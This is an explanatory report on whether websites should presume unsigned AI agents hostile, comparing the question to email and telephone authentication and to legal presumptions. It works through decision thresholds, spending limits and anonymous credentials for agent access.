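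The perfect score probably overstates how well the classifier would work at a real shop. The agents ran on a few test machines and cloud servers, and the students used their own computers, so the classifier could partly learn to recognise the machines. An agent in a customer's own browser would have that customer's fingerprint. The classifier could also recognise only seven agents and wasn't designed to identify new ones. Every shop's website is unfamiliar in some way, and scores based on behaviour alone fell sharply on an unfamiliar task.

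The number of human runs is also too small to measure rare mistakes. A fifth of 546 is about 110, and even if a classifier makes no mistakes in 110 independent runs, its true error rate could plausibly be almost 3%. Small error rates matter because a shop has so many human visitors. Take the second row of the earlier table, where 95% of honest agents sign, and add 900,000 honest people who don't. Only about 0.5% of all unsigned visitors are then hostile. A detector that recognises 99% of agents changes this as follows:

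| People wrongly flagged as agents | Share of flagged, unsigned visitors who are hostile |
|---|---|
| 1% | 26% |
| 0.1% | 47% |
| None | 51% |

A detector can make a missing signature much more informative, but the shop still can't use it to tell whether an agent is hostile. Comet moves the mouse the same way for a fraudster as for an honest customer.

For that, the shop needs evidence about what the visitor does. Suppose 20% of hostile agents change the delivery address straight after logging in, but only 1% of honest ones do, a likelihood ratio of 20. If 95% of honest senders are unsigned, an unsigned sender who does this has about a 52% chance of being hostile, almost entirely because of the address change. If only 5% of honest senders are unsigned, the chance is about 95%.

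Multiplying the ratios assumes that the two pieces of evidence are independent given whether the sender is honest or hostile, and they may not be. For instance, a privacy tool might both remove signatures and hide mouse movements, and a shop that counted these as two separate warnings would be too suspicious of the tool's users.

Wang and colleagues expect an arms race, since agents could learn to type and move the mouse like people. Hostile operators have the strongest reason to train their agents to do this, while honest ones may not care whether a shop recognises their agents. Suppose the detector still finds 99% of honest agents but only 20% of hostile ones, and wrongly flags 0.1% of people. The hostile share of flagged, unsigned visitors then falls from 47% to 15%, and the shop mistakes most of the hostile agents for people.

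## How email and telephone networks treat unsigned messages

For decades, anyone could put any company's name on an email or any number on a caller display, because neither network verified who was sending or calling. Engineers have since added signatures and similar checks to both. Receivers at first ignored a missing signature, as most websites now do with AI agents, and later began to act on it.

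### Three checks on an email

Suppose the shoe shop emails an order confirmation from orders@shop.example to a customer's Gmail address. Google can run three checks on it.

SPF (Sender Policy Framework) checks the machine that delivers the message. The shop lists the network addresses of its mail servers in the DNS, and Google checks whether the message came from one of them. The owner of a domain that sends no mail can publish a record that authorises no servers, so receivers know that any mail in its name is fake. *Lazy Gatekeepers* (2025), a scan of 12 million domains, found SPF records on 56.5% of them. Among domains that had a record but no server for incoming mail, 53.1% used the record to forbid all sending.

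DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail) adds a signature to an email, much as Web Bot Auth does to a web request. The shop's mail server signs the text of the message and some of its headers with a private key, and Google fetches the matching public key from the DNS. The signature stays valid whichever machine delivers the message, but a change to a signed part breaks it. Legitimate mail systems make such changes so often that the DKIM standard advises receivers to treat a message with a failed signature like an unsigned one.

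DMARC (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance) connects these checks to the name the customer sees. A fraudster who owns fraud.example can pass SPF and DKIM for that domain and still write shop.example in the From line. A message passes DMARC only if SPF or DKIM succeeds for a domain that matches the one in the From line. The shop also publishes a policy for messages that fail, and *The Coverage Gap* (2026) lists three options. The shop can ask receivers to take no special action ("none"), treat the message as suspicious ("quarantine"), or refuse it ("reject").

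Receivers can send the shop reports on mail that uses its name. The shop can start with "none", use the reports to find any of its own systems that fail the checks, and move to "reject" once all its systems pass. From then on, a failure is good evidence that a message didn't come directly from the shop.

Organisations adopt these checks quickly when somebody can order them to. In 2017, a US directive required civilian federal agencies to set up all three and set their DMARC policy to "reject" within a year. The share of agencies using DMARC rose from about 14% to over 91% in eighteen months, according to *The Coverage Gap*, and later passed 99%.

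### From optional checks to rejected mail

Nobody could give the whole internet such an order, but a few companies run the mailboxes that most senders want to reach. Google began by requiring some form of authentication on all mail to Gmail addresses. The number of unauthenticated messages Gmail users received then fell by 75%, according to Google's *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox*. Google still thought that many bulk senders configured their systems poorly, which let attackers hide among them.

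In February 2024, Google and Yahoo introduced stricter rules for bulk senders. Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ* defines a bulk sender as anyone who sends 5,000 or more messages a day to Gmail accounts. Bulk senders need SPF, DKIM and a DMARC policy, and must make it easy to unsubscribe. DMARC Report's *Google and Yahoo's new email authentication policy for 2024* explains that smaller senders need only SPF or DKIM, and no DMARC policy.

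Google tightened enforcement in stages. It first returned temporary errors for a small portion of noncompliant messages, with codes for the problems senders needed to fix, and planned to start rejecting mail gradually in April 2024, according to HKCERT's *Google now blocks spoofed emails for better phishing protection*. In November 2025, Google increased both temporary and permanent rejections.

Microsoft followed on 5 May 2025 with a similar threshold for its consumer mailboxes. According to Microsoft's *Fix NDR error "550 5.7.515" in Outlook.com*, high-volume senders must pass both SPF and DKIM and publish a DMARC record. Accounts of the penalty differ. Microsoft's *Policies, Practices, and Guidelines* describes sending failing mail to the junk folder first and possibly rejecting it later, while EasyDMARC's *Outlook's new email authentication requirements for high-volume senders* describes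 immediate rejection, even if the domain's own policy is "none". By early June, at least one sender was complaining of rejected mail. If EasyDMARC is right, bulk senders can no longer get failing mail delivered to these mailboxes by setting their policy to "none".

Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter*, citing Forbes, relays the effects Google reported. Gmail users received 65% fewer unauthenticated messages, a drop of 265 billion in 2024, and 50% more bulk senders followed good security practice. If the first two figures describe the same drop, Gmail users still received about 143 billion unauthenticated messages that year (265 / 0.65 − 265). Valimail, which sells email authentication, also saw 2.5 million domains publish new authentication records in the first sixty days of 2024.

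These figures measure unauthenticated mail, not spam. A spammer can register a domain and pass all three checks. When Google announced the rules, it said its filters already stopped more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware. The rules probably did more to make senders' names reliable than to reduce spam directly.

Reliable names let receivers keep records of how senders behave. Google and Yahoo also require bulk senders to keep their spam rate below 0.3%, so a shop that sends 10,000 messages must receive fewer than 30 spam reports. A signed newsletter can still go to the junk folder if enough recipients report it as spam.

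### Small senders and forwarded mail

A running club with 200 members stays under the threshold of 5,000 messages, so it avoids most of the work. Otherwise, there is little evidence of how honest senders fared, because none of Google's three figures covers legitimate messages that its rules rejected. One customer, commenting on Microsoft's *Strengthening Email Ecosystem*, reported that Outlook was blocking business-critical mail even though SPF, DKIM and DMARC all passed. Another user suggested that the domain in the From line might not match the one that passed the checks. One complaint isn't enough to tell how common such errors are, but it shows that a sender can try to comply and still not know why its mail bounces.

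Forwarding can make a genuine message fail authentication even when the original sender has set everything up correctly. Suppose the customer's old university address forwards the shop's confirmation to Gmail. SPF fails because the university's server isn't on the shop's list. DKIM still passes if the university doesn't change the message, but a mailing list that adds a footer breaks the signature. If both checks fail and the shop's policy is "reject", Google may refuse the message.

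ARC (Authenticated Received Chain) lets a forwarding server attach a signed record of the checks it made when the message arrived. According to Google's *Email sender guidelines*, Gmail treats a forwarded message as unauthenticated if this record shows an earlier failure, even if the message now passes SPF or DKIM. If the record shows an earlier pass, Gmail still makes its own check. This makes sense because a dishonest forwarder has a reason to fake a pass but little reason to fake a failure.

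### How telephone companies sign calls

Caller ID spoofing means showing a false number to the person being called. US telephone companies use a system called STIR/SHAKEN against it, in which, unlike in email, the caller's telephone company vouches for the caller. When the shoe shop rings a customer about a delivery, its provider signs a short token containing the shop's number and a grade called an attestation, and sends it with the call. The customer's provider checks the signature and can use the result when deciding whether to label or block the call.

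The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telephone regulator, describes the three grades in the FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026):

| Attestation | What the signing provider claims |
|---|---|
| A (full) | It put the call onto the network, knows the customer, and has verified the customer's right to use the number |
| B (partial) | It put the call onto the network and knows the customer, but has not verified the right to the number |
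| C (gateway) | It has no relationship with the caller, for example because the call came from abroad, or it can't meet the conditions for A or B |

A call with a C may still show its true number. The grade only means that the provider can't vouch for it.

The Secure Telephone Identity Governance Authority (STI-GA), an industry body, sets the rules for who may sign and can withdraw a provider's authorisation. Its *2025 STIGA Public Report* (2026) records that it removed and added many providers that year after FCC orders. Congress told the FCC to require providers to deploy the signing system on their internet-based networks by 30 June 2021, though some received extensions (FCC, 2026).

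### Why many calls arrive without a signature

The token travels in a message format that only internet-based telephone networks use. If a call crosses an older circuit, the token is lost, even if the call later returns to a modern network. The customer's provider then can't tell whether the shop's provider failed to sign the call or a company in between dropped the signature. *Secure and Efficient Out-of-band Call Metadata Transmission* (2025) describes a proposed remedy in which providers send the token separately over the internet while the call takes the older route.

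These losses are large enough that the share of signed calls has at times fallen. TransNexus, which sells call-authentication software, found that the share among calls reaching its customers fell from 49% in October 2024 to 38% in September 2025, even though more providers were signing. The company suspected in *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from September 2025* (2025) that some providers were deliberately using older circuits to hide which calls they had signed. The share then recovered, reaching a record 54.8% in August 2026, according to *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026).

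Signing rates vary widely between carriers. TNS (2026), which analyses calls for carriers, found that the seven largest US carriers signed about 85% of the traffic they exchanged with other carriers, while the rest signed about 20%.

These shares limit how much one can infer from a missing signature. Even if every unlawful call lacked a signature, the likelihood ratio would be only 1 divided by the share of lawful calls without one. Since most calls are lawful, the unsigned share of all calls is a fair estimate of the unsigned share of lawful ones.

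| Calls | Share without a signature | Highest possible likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| From the seven largest carriers | 15% | 6.7 |
| All calls on arrival, August 2026 | 45% | 2.2 |
| From other carriers | 80% | 1.25 |

A missing signature from a small carrier is therefore almost useless as evidence, regardless of how fraudsters behave, but one from a large carrier could be worth investigating.

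### Robocalls with valid signatures

The true ratios are lower than these limits because many illegal calls carry signatures. The FCC cites a figure from Numeracle, a caller-identity company, that 48% of illegal calls have an A attestation. At most 52% can then be unsigned, which lowers the limit for all calls from 2.2 to about 1.15. This is a rough estimate because the two figures come from different sets of calls, but it suggests that a missing signature barely changes the odds that a call is illegal.

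The American Bankers Association examined 12,900 calls that illegally showed the numbers of 47 large banks, retailers and healthcare providers, and more than half had an A or a B. In the best-known case, the provider Lingo Telecom gave an A to 3,978 spoofed robocalls that imitated President Biden's voice. Lingo had relied on its customer's general assurance that the customer had a right to the numbers it used.

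The grades still carry some information. In August 2026, TransNexus classed 1.6% of calls with an A as robocalls, 3.8% of those with a B and 7.8% of those with a C. But calls with an A are so common that they made up about 39% of signed robocalls, calculated from the same figures. Blocking every call below an A would miss those robocalls and turn away many honest callers. Convo, which relays calls for Deaf people, told the FCC that its telephone company planned to give its users' calls a C and that Convo had no affordable way to fix this.

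The signer's record helps separate good calls from bad ones with the same grade. ZipDX, a conferencing company, found that 25 carriers accounted for 80% of the problem calls it analysed. For this reason, TransNexus urges receiving companies to use each signer's reputation. They don't always do so. The National Consumer Law Center told the FCC that other providers kept carrying scam calls from SK Teleco even after repeated investigations had traced such calls to it.

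### The FCC's proposal to block unsigned calls

In May 2026, the FCC proposed that US providers block unsigned calls that show a North American number and arrive over an internet-based connection. The rule would exempt emergency calls, calls arriving over older circuits, and calls that US gateway companies receive from abroad. The FCC reasons that all providers must already sign calls on their internet-based networks, so an unsigned call on one is "presumptively unlawful".

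This presumption is much narrower than it sounds, because the FCC excludes the routes on which legitimate calls most often lose their signatures. The FCC also proposes to make a missing signature more informative on the remaining routes. A company that receives an unsigned call from an older circuit would have to sign it with a C before passing it on over a modern network, and no company could route a call over an older circuit to strip its signature.

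The FCC asks whether fraudsters would respond by moving entirely to the older circuits. The rule would also miss unlawful calls that have signatures. ZipDX reports that the originating provider had signed the call in about 65% of tracebacks, the investigations that follow a suspicious call back to its source. Tracebacks cover a sample of suspected unlawful calls, so the percentage may not hold for all of them. *Robocalls* (2026) cites earlier research that found STIR/SHAKEN has failed to reduce the volume of robocalls, mainly because of foreign calls and older circuits.

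### What the two networks did differently

Email providers decide for themselves how to treat unsigned messages, while Congress and the FCC set the default for unsigned calls. Google and Microsoft had good reason to be strict because spam hurts their own users, and few bulk senders can do without access to those users' mailboxes. Telephone companies are paid for the calls they carry, including unwanted ones, so many had less reason to turn away bad customers. Companies such as Cloudflare are more like Google in this respect, because they filter traffic for the websites that AI agents want to visit.

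The two networks also tightened their rules at different stages of adoption. Google had already cut unauthenticated mail by 75% before it introduced the bulk-sender rules, but its published reductions don't show what share of honest mail passed the checks. The domain scan in *Lazy Gatekeepers* can't establish that share either, because a few domains send a large share of all mail and half of the domains it scanned may send hardly any. When the FCC proposed blocking unsigned calls, only 38% of calls arrived signed, according to the latest figure it cited, which helps explain why it exempted so many routes.

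Both networks came to need reputation as well as signatures. Email receivers applied reputation more consistently by holding each bulk sender to a measurable spam limit, whereas a telephone company with a bad record could often find another company to carry its calls.

Reputation is harder to apply to agents. A mail domain or telephone number often keeps the same holder for years, while an agent may be one of millions of copies that each last a few minutes. A spam rate of 0.3% is meaningful for a domain that sends 10,000 messages, but not for a copy that makes 20 requests and disappears. Reputation therefore has to attach to the operator, as it does with large mail services that send for millions of people under one domain. Receivers expect those services to close a spammer's account. An operator could likewise cut off a user who misuses its agent, but a shop that sees only the operator's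 signature can't tell the operator which user that was.

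## Should unsigned agents be presumed hostile?

A presumption is a rule for how to treat a party whose status is unknown, and evidence can overturn it. A court, for example, presumes that a defendant is innocent until the prosecution proves otherwise. This presumption determines who has to bring evidence and what happens if nobody does. It doesn't require the judge to believe that the defendant is probably innocent.

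The shoe shop needs a similar rule, because it has to answer an unsigned agent before it knows whom it is dealing with. It could put the agent in one of three categories:

- Hostile: the shop assumes that somebody behind the agent means harm. It might block the agent everywhere and warn other shops.
- Unknown: the shop assumes nothing either way. It might serve the agent and watch what it does.
- Not entitled to this action: the agent hasn't shown what the action requires, whatever its intentions. The shop refuses the action and leaves the rest of the site open.

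Many arguments for refusing unsigned agents support only refusing requests they aren't known to be authorized to make, although people often present them as reasons to presume hostility. A bank clerk can refuse to discuss an account with a stranger without accusing the stranger of theft. Even a signed agent from a famous operator isn't entitled to redirect a parcel without the customer's permission.

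### When refusing costs less than admitting

Let p be the chance that a sender is hostile, b the cost of refusing an honest sender and h the cost of admitting a hostile one. Refusing costs the shop (1 − p)b on average, and admitting costs it ph. The shop should therefore refuse when ph is greater than (1 − p)b, which is the same as:

p > b / (b + h)

The table applies this rule to the earlier example's three chances that an unsigned sender is hostile, which varied with how many honest senders sign.

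| Request | b | h | Refuse above | At 5% | At 51% | At 91% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make a payment | 1 | 50 | 2% | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Read a public page | 4 | 1 | 80% | Admit | Admit | Refuse |

In the 5% column, the missing signature has almost nothing to do with why the shop refuses the payment. Across all senders, 5% are hostile, which is above the shop's 2% threshold, so it would refuse an average sender too. It accepts payments from signed senders because only about 1% of them are hostile.

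The thresholds are only as accurate as the estimates of b and h. If a refused customer never comes back, b might be 10 instead of 1. That raises the threshold for payments to about 17%, so the shop should accept a payment that has a 5% chance of being hostile. Real shops routinely accept payments from unsigned browsers because fraud is much rarer than in this example. If 1 payment in 1,000 is hostile, the shop should accept it even when h is 50.

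The rule also assumes that a refusal stops a hostile sender. If half the hostile senders come back disguised as people, refusing prevents only half the harm, and the threshold for a public page rises from 80% to 89%.

### The case for refusing

Security engineers often design systems to deny by default, because they can list everything a system needs but not every possible attack. A firewall, for example, can block every connection except those on a list. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency describes a related approach for AI agents that use an organisation's systems. Each agent works under controls such as least privilege, meaning it gets only the permissions its task requires, and staff can audit and reverse its actions. The case for denying by default is strong for payments and customer accounts, but weaker for a shop's product pages, which are published for strangers to read.

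Accountability is another reason to refuse unsigned agents. According to a draft framework for agent identity posted to the IETF, current internet protocols can't establish which agent performed an autonomous action, whether that agent had authority, or whether others can check the evidence. A shop that accepts an order from an unsigned agent may have nobody to complain to if the order goes wrong. But an agent that uses a customer's account gives the shop the customer's name, card and address. The argument is therefore strongest against agents with neither a signature nor an account.

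Refusal also puts pressure on operators to sign. If the shop treats signed and unsigned agents alike, an operator gains nothing by signing. Large email providers such as Google tightened their rules in stages, and more bulk senders then authenticated their mail. As more honest operators sign, a missing signature becomes better evidence of hostility, which can partly justify the pressure. In the meantime, the shop turns away honest operators who haven't started signing. A single shoe shop has far less leverage than Google, since an operator can send its customers to another shop.

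Loosemore (2026), in *Know Your Agent*, a briefing for the leaders of public services and established businesses, turns these ideas into three checks on every consequential request by an agent:

1. The service checks the operator's signature. Loosemore's rule is "No signature, no entry."
2. It checks that the user's permission covers this exact action and hasn't expired.
3. It applies its own limits, such as a spending cap, and asks the user to confirm anything unusual or irreversible.

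If the request passes every check, the service carries it out and issues a receipt. If any check fails, the service politely refuses and gives a reason, treating the requester as someone who lacks the right credentials rather than as hostile.

The second check needs a permission that software can read, such as a delegation token. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) outlines a way to turn permissions stated in ordinary language into rules that a service can enforce and audit.

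Loosemore's slogan, "No signature, no entry", is stricter than the rest of the briefing. Some agents will use the customer's own browser or phone app, and a service can't refuse them for lacking a signature if it doesn't know they are there. Loosemore therefore wants services to treat a login as evidence that somebody controls the account, not as proof that a person is clicking. Limits on the action itself have to protect the service when an agent is undeclared, and they also help when an attacker has hijacked an agent with a valid signature. So the slogan can work for an interface built for agents, but not for the website or app that customers ordinarily use.

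Loosemore doesn't yet know whether an approach that suits payments will suit benefits, health and housing. In those services, refusing an honest party can do much more harm than losing a sale, because someone whose agent can't file a benefits claim has no other office to try. A service can also receive too many requests even when none are hostile. Objections to property-tax valuations in one Dutch municipality rose by 400% after a company launched an AI platform for filing them, and many of those objections may have been justified.

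### The case against refusing

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, campaigns against parts of Web Bot Auth. It accepts that AI bots can slow websites down or take them offline, and it welcomes the effort to protect sites from overload. But it objects that once bots identify themselves cryptographically, site owners could admit only those on an approved list and charge for a place on it. Researchers, archivists and startups that couldn't pay would lose access, and owners could also keep out competitors and dissidents. EFF lists journalism, the Internet Archive, price comparison and accessibility tools among the things at stake.

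Site owners can already block bots by their network address or behaviour. Signatures make this easier, because an owner can admit a few partners by their keys and block everything else that looks automated. EFF's warning is therefore a stronger argument against presuming that unsigned bots are hostile than against signing, since an approved list would shut nobody out if sites served unsigned bots reasonably well.

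Some lists favour large operators. Nemethi (2025), in *Web Bot Auth, not for agents*, supports signed requests but criticises Cloudflare's programme for recognising bots and agents. At the time, an operator had to apply, meet Cloudflare's policies and generate enough traffic, and Cloudflare delisted bots that became inactive. An agent with a hundred users could sign every request correctly and still not qualify. Nemethi's view that the vetting helps Cloudflare's customers and protects Cloudflare's business seems fair.

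The Web Bot Auth group heard similar objections in Montréal on 4 November 2025. According to the IETF minutes (2025), Daniel Gillmor imagined a bot from Consumer Reports, the American product-testing organisation, that is meant to check the prices an anonymous shopper would see but has to identify itself. Samuel Schlesinger found the example very compelling and said it would be a bad outcome if the standard let a site block Consumer Reports.

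Alissa Cooper asked whether sites care about a bot's identity itself or only use it as a proxy for the bot's behaviour, and thought it was a poor proxy. Cooper is right about first visits, but on later visits a site can link the identity to a record of the bot's past behaviour. Cloudflare has since moved some way towards Cooper's view. Its *Continuous accountability for Verified bots* (2026) acknowledges that identity alone doesn't guarantee responsible behaviour, and introduces a system that keeps checking whether verified bots respect robots.txt and error 429, which sites send to visitors that make too many requests.

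Gillmor also suggested that sites might keep trying to block scrapers, and scrapers might keep evading them, whatever the group did. In that case, he thought, the overall effect of Web Bot Auth would be a fast lane for well-resourced providers. Cooper likewise expected commercial operators to be fine and wanted the group to focus on honest, independent ones with less money. How serious this problem is depends on what operators must provide to be accepted. A domain and a key cost very little, but a volume threshold, a licence fee or a two-year record of good behaviour may be out of reach. Mark Nottingham pointed to the last of these, warning that traffic could concentrate in a few bots because reputations build up over time.

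The minutes contain no figures on how many small operators would lose access, so these worries are informed but unmeasured. Nearly all of them concern reading, since archives, price testers and researchers mostly want public pages. The case for refusing unsigned agents is strongest for payments and accounts, so a shop could accept most of both arguments by being strict with unsigned agents that place orders and lenient with those that only read pages.

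### The presumption of civilian status

The law of war has the opposite presumption. Under Article 50 of Additional Protocol I, soldiers who are unsure whether a person is a civilian must treat that person as one. Article 37 helps keep this rule workable by forbidding fighters to pretend to be civilians, because each fighter who does so gives soldiers a reason to suspect real civilians.

There are good reasons for the rule. Most people in a war zone are usually civilians, and they wear nothing to prove it, so a missing uniform is normal. A person 300 metres away can't easily offer a soldier better proof. Nobody can undo a mistaken killing, so b is very large. If killing a civilian is 20 times as bad as sparing a fighter, the threshold for shooting is a 20/21 probability, or about 95%, that the person is a fighter.

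The protection has limits. Civilians lose it while they take a direct part in the fighting. When the United Kingdom ratified the Protocol in 1998, it declared that the presumption applies only if substantial doubt remains after an assessment, and doesn't override a commander's duty to protect the troops. A soldier at a checkpoint who presumes that a driver is a civilian can still stop the driver, ask for papers and refuse passage. Similarly, a state may intercept a silent airliner without being free to shoot it down.

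Only some of these reasons apply to the shop's visitors. Most of its unsigned visitors are harmless too, and people with ordinary browsers have no way to sign. But an agent's operator could usually sign at modest cost, so an unsigned agent has less claim to the benefit of the doubt. The shop's mistakes are also easier to correct. The comparison with the checkpoint applies best, because a shop can presume that an unsigned agent is harmless and still refuse to let it redirect a parcel.

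### Limiting the action instead of the agent

The shop usually has more choices than the two in the decision rule above. Suppose asking a customer to confirm a payment costs the shop 0.1 per order in messages and lost patience, and stops 90% of hostile payments. The shop might also cap spending, which reduces the harm of a hostile payment from 50 to 5. The table shows the average cost per order if the cap doesn't hinder honest customers.

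| What the shop does | At 5% | At 51% | At 91% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts the payment | 2.50 | 25.50 | 45.50 |
| Refuses it | 0.95 | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| Asks for confirmation | 0.35 | 2.65 | 4.65 |
| Asks for confirmation and caps the amount | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.56 |

At 5%, asking for confirmation costs the shop about a third as much as refusing. At 51%, confirmation is too weak on its own, but combining it with the cap costs less than refusing. At 91%, the shop should refuse, because it would turn away few honest customers.

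Each of these measures can fail in practice:

- Rate limits suit product pages, because one page view does little harm and a million may do a lot. But the shop needs something to count by. A limit of 100 pages a day per network address still lets a scraper with 10,000 addresses take a million pages.
- Confirmation has to reach the customer by a route the agent doesn't control. An agent that can read the customer's text messages can approve its own orders. People who get dozens of such requests a day may also start approving them without reading.
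- A spending cap should apply to each customer's daily total. Otherwise an agent can split a €1,400 order into ten orders of €140.
- A receipt lets the customer notice and challenge an order, but only if the customer reads it. An agent that manages the customer's inbox might file it away.
- Reversal works for payments and for parcels that haven't left the warehouse. The shop can't take back a home address that it has shown to a thief. A dishonest customer can also keep the shoes and blame the agent for ordering them.

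Some companies are building limits into how agents pay. Cloudflare (2026) has announced wallets that will give agents a verifiable identity and let them buy content and online services on their own within set limits.

Most of these measures work even if the shop can't tell whether its visitor is an agent. If it applies the same limits to everyone, it doesn't have to decide what to presume about unsigned agents, and it gains some protection against human thieves. Eric Rescorla proposed something similar in Montréal. To preserve anonymous browsing, he suggested asking how to protect sites from bots that generate heavy traffic instead of how to tell particular bots apart.

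A shop has good reason to relax its limits for agents with a good record, though, and the difference in limits then revives the dispute. An archive can copy 50,000 pages in a little over eight hours at 100 pages a minute, but it needs about five weeks at one page a minute, which its staff would find little different from a refusal. Any gap between the two limits also creates a fast lane of the kind Gillmor described.

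So graded treatment mostly turns the dispute into one about limits, which is easier to settle. The shop and the archive can bargain over a number of pages, and the shop can try a looser limit for a week and see what happens to its servers. It can't run a test like that to find out whether unsigned agents in general are hostile.

### How large sites and networks treat agents now

Large marketplaces mostly regulate what agents do, and a signature doesn't replace their permission. eBay's terms from 20 February 2026 forbid bots that lack its permission, including "any end-to-end flow that attempts to place orders without human review", according to PYMNTS's *eBay Blocks Use of AI ‘Buy-For-Me’ Agents*. CX Network's *eBay puts third-party AI agents on watchlist* reports that eBay had already published a similar policy for bots in December 2025, with further instructions for its shopping-cart pages.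 The mention of human review suggests that eBay worries at least as much about unsupervised orders as about anonymous visitors.

Amazon now has rules for the software that sellers use, in addition to its conditions for shoppers. Under its *Business Solutions Agreement updates effective March 4, 2026*, sellers' AI agents must identify themselves as automated, follow a new agent policy and stop if Amazon asks, so disclosure doesn't guarantee access. Sellers replied that the scope was unclear. One asked whether a service that claims reimbursements counts as an agent, and another worried that the rules might cover ordinary software that fetches orders.

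Visa and Mastercard approve agents in advance. Cloudflare's *Securing agentic commerce* explains that their schemes cover shopping agents registered with a payment network. This is the kind of approved list EFF fears, but it covers payments, where a strict rule is easiest to defend.

US courts have so far given sites only limited help against undeclared agents. After the Ninth Circuit's August ruling, the law firm Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) advises site owners not to assume that anti-hacking laws will work against an agent that reaches their sites through a customer's computer. Those laws might still apply if the AI company's servers contact the site, or if the company controls the agent more closely. Site owners therefore have the most legal leverage over agents that run in the cloud, which are also easier to recognise and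 more likely to sign.

MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026) reports that the judges also thought banning Perplexity's agent "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology".

Cloudflare leaves most of the choice to site owners. Its *See the agents, set the terms* (2026) introduced tools that show owners which personal agents visit and let them manage access. For example, an owner can block some agents only on pages with ads, according to Rijo. None of these companies treats every unsigned visitor as hostile.

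### Cloudflare's proposal to treat agents as intermediaries

On 5 November 2026, Cloudflare published a position paper by Bryan Becker on agents that run outside the user's device, such as Meta's Muse and OpenAI's dots. Rijo reports that Becker lists 14 problems these agents create for websites, which end up paying for disputed purchases and for articles that agents read without anyone seeing an advertisement.

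Becker describes the agent as an intermediary between the user and the site. VPNs, which relay people's traffic and hide their network addresses, are an older example. Sites could once block VPNs and ask users to switch them off. Becker argues that this approach "stops working when the majority of traffic is agentic", but gives no current figure for agent traffic and doesn't say when it will become the majority. Agents accounted for a tiny share of traffic in 2025, so many sites may be able to keep blocking them for some time.

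Becker proposes the Intermediation Principle as an alternative to blocking. The business relationship between users and sites, and everyone's security responsibilities, should be the same whether or not an agent acts between them. A site should be able to recognise, serve and hold accountable a user who comes through an agent. It should also be able to recognise the agent and its operator, because agents can do things people can't, such as work around the clock and in parallel. Becker also sets out four levels of user identity and argues for the Trusted Agent Delegation coalition.

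The principle amounts to a bargain in which the operator identifies its agent and the site serves the user as it would a direct visitor. A site that accepted it could hardly refuse an agent just for being an agent, and neither Amazon nor eBay has offered that much. But the bargain puts the burden of proof on operators, and small ones could again miss out on preferential treatment if the standards are expensive to meet.

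The paper deals only briefly with agents that run on the user's own machine, such as Comet's Assistant. For these agents, a shop still has to rely mainly on limits that apply to everyone.

Users may also give up some privacy in this exchange, unless their agents can prove what a site needs to know without revealing whom they work for.

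## Anonymous credentials as an alternative to named identity

To protect its servers, an online shop only needs to know that no visitor is requesting too many pages, not who the visitors are. Anonymous credentials can help by proving that a visitor belongs to an approved group without identifying the visitor. The group might be the subscribers of a VPN service, or agents whose operators have agreed to certain limits.

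### Decentralised, anonymous, accountable

Cloudflare's *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026) argues that a system for controlling access can have only two of three properties. It can be decentralised (no single body decides who takes part), anonymous, or accountable (misconduct affects how others treat a party later). Cloudflare supports this with an example for each pair:

| Pair | Example | The difficulty |
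|---|---|---|
| Decentralised and anonymous | The web by default | A blocked visitor can return with a new account and a clean record |
| Decentralised and accountable | "Log in with" buttons | A third party learns which sites the visitor uses |
| Anonymous and accountable | No widely used system for visitors | Somebody has to set rules and enforce them |

Cloudflare presents this as an observation, without formal definitions or proof, and ends the same article hoping for a system that is private, open and accountable. But there is a good argument for it. If anyone can get a new anonymous identity for free, a bad record has no consequences, so an accountable system has to make identities scarce, and somebody has to control the supply. Many organisations could share that control, though, and accountability comes in degrees, so a design may be able to keep some of each property.

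### How Privacy Pass hides the link

Privacy Pass began in 2018 as a way to spare users of the anonymity network Tor from Cloudflare's constant CAPTCHAs (Mozilla, 2026). *The Privacy Pass Architecture* (Davidson, Iyengar and Wood, 2024) describes four roles. The client is the visitor's software. The attester checks something about the client, such as whether it has solved a CAPTCHA. The issuer signs tokens for clients that pass, and the site accepts the tokens. One company can play several roles.

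At the shoe shop, it would work like this:

1. The shop asks the visitor's browser for a token from an issuer the shop trusts.
2. If the browser has none, it first passes the attester's check.
3. The browser picks a random token, disguises it and sends it to the issuer, which signs it without seeing the original.
4. The browser removes the disguise and sends the signed token to the shop.
5. The shop checks the signature and makes sure that nobody has used the token before.

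One standard version uses RSA, so the toy key from the shop's first signature check can show how the disguise works. Its public key is 33 and 3, and its private key is 7. Suppose the token is 13. The browser picks a secret number, 2, multiplies 13 by 2 cubed, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 5. The issuer raises 5 to the 7th power, divides by 33 and returns the remainder, 14. The browser divides 14 by its secret 2 and gets 7. This is a valid signature on 13, because 7 cubed divided by 33 leaves 13.

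The issuer has seen only 5 and 14. If the shop later shows the issuer the token 13 and the signature 7, the issuer can't tell which visit they came from, because a token of 8 with a secret number of 7 would also have produced 5 and 14.

Davidson and colleagues warn that, despite the mathematics, a network address can still connect the two visits, and a dishonest issuer could use a different key for each client to recognise that client's tokens later.

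Clients use billions of these tokens a day on Cloudflare's network, mainly for services that hide people's network addresses. But if a visitor gets 100 tokens and misbehaves after using two, nobody can cancel the other 98. Each token also works only once, which is inconvenient for a crawler that loads thousands of pages.

### Alice and Bob visit the shop

*Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) proposes a more flexible system for bots. It uses zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

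Suppose Alice is a bot that compares prices and Bob is a bot that archives web pages.

1. **Registration.** Alice and Bob each register with an anchor, an organisation that vets bots. The anchor might ask for proof that the operator is a registered company or owns a domain, or it might charge $100.
2. **Endorsement.** The anchor gives each bot a signed statement that it has passed. The anchor knows which bot has which endorsement.
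3. **Zero-knowledge proof.** On its first visit to the shop, Alice keeps the endorsement to itself. It proves only that it has a valid one from this anchor and hasn't already used it at this shop in the current period, for example today.
4. **Credential.** The shop's moderator, which is the service that controls access, gives Alice a credential with a usage limit, say 1,000 pages.
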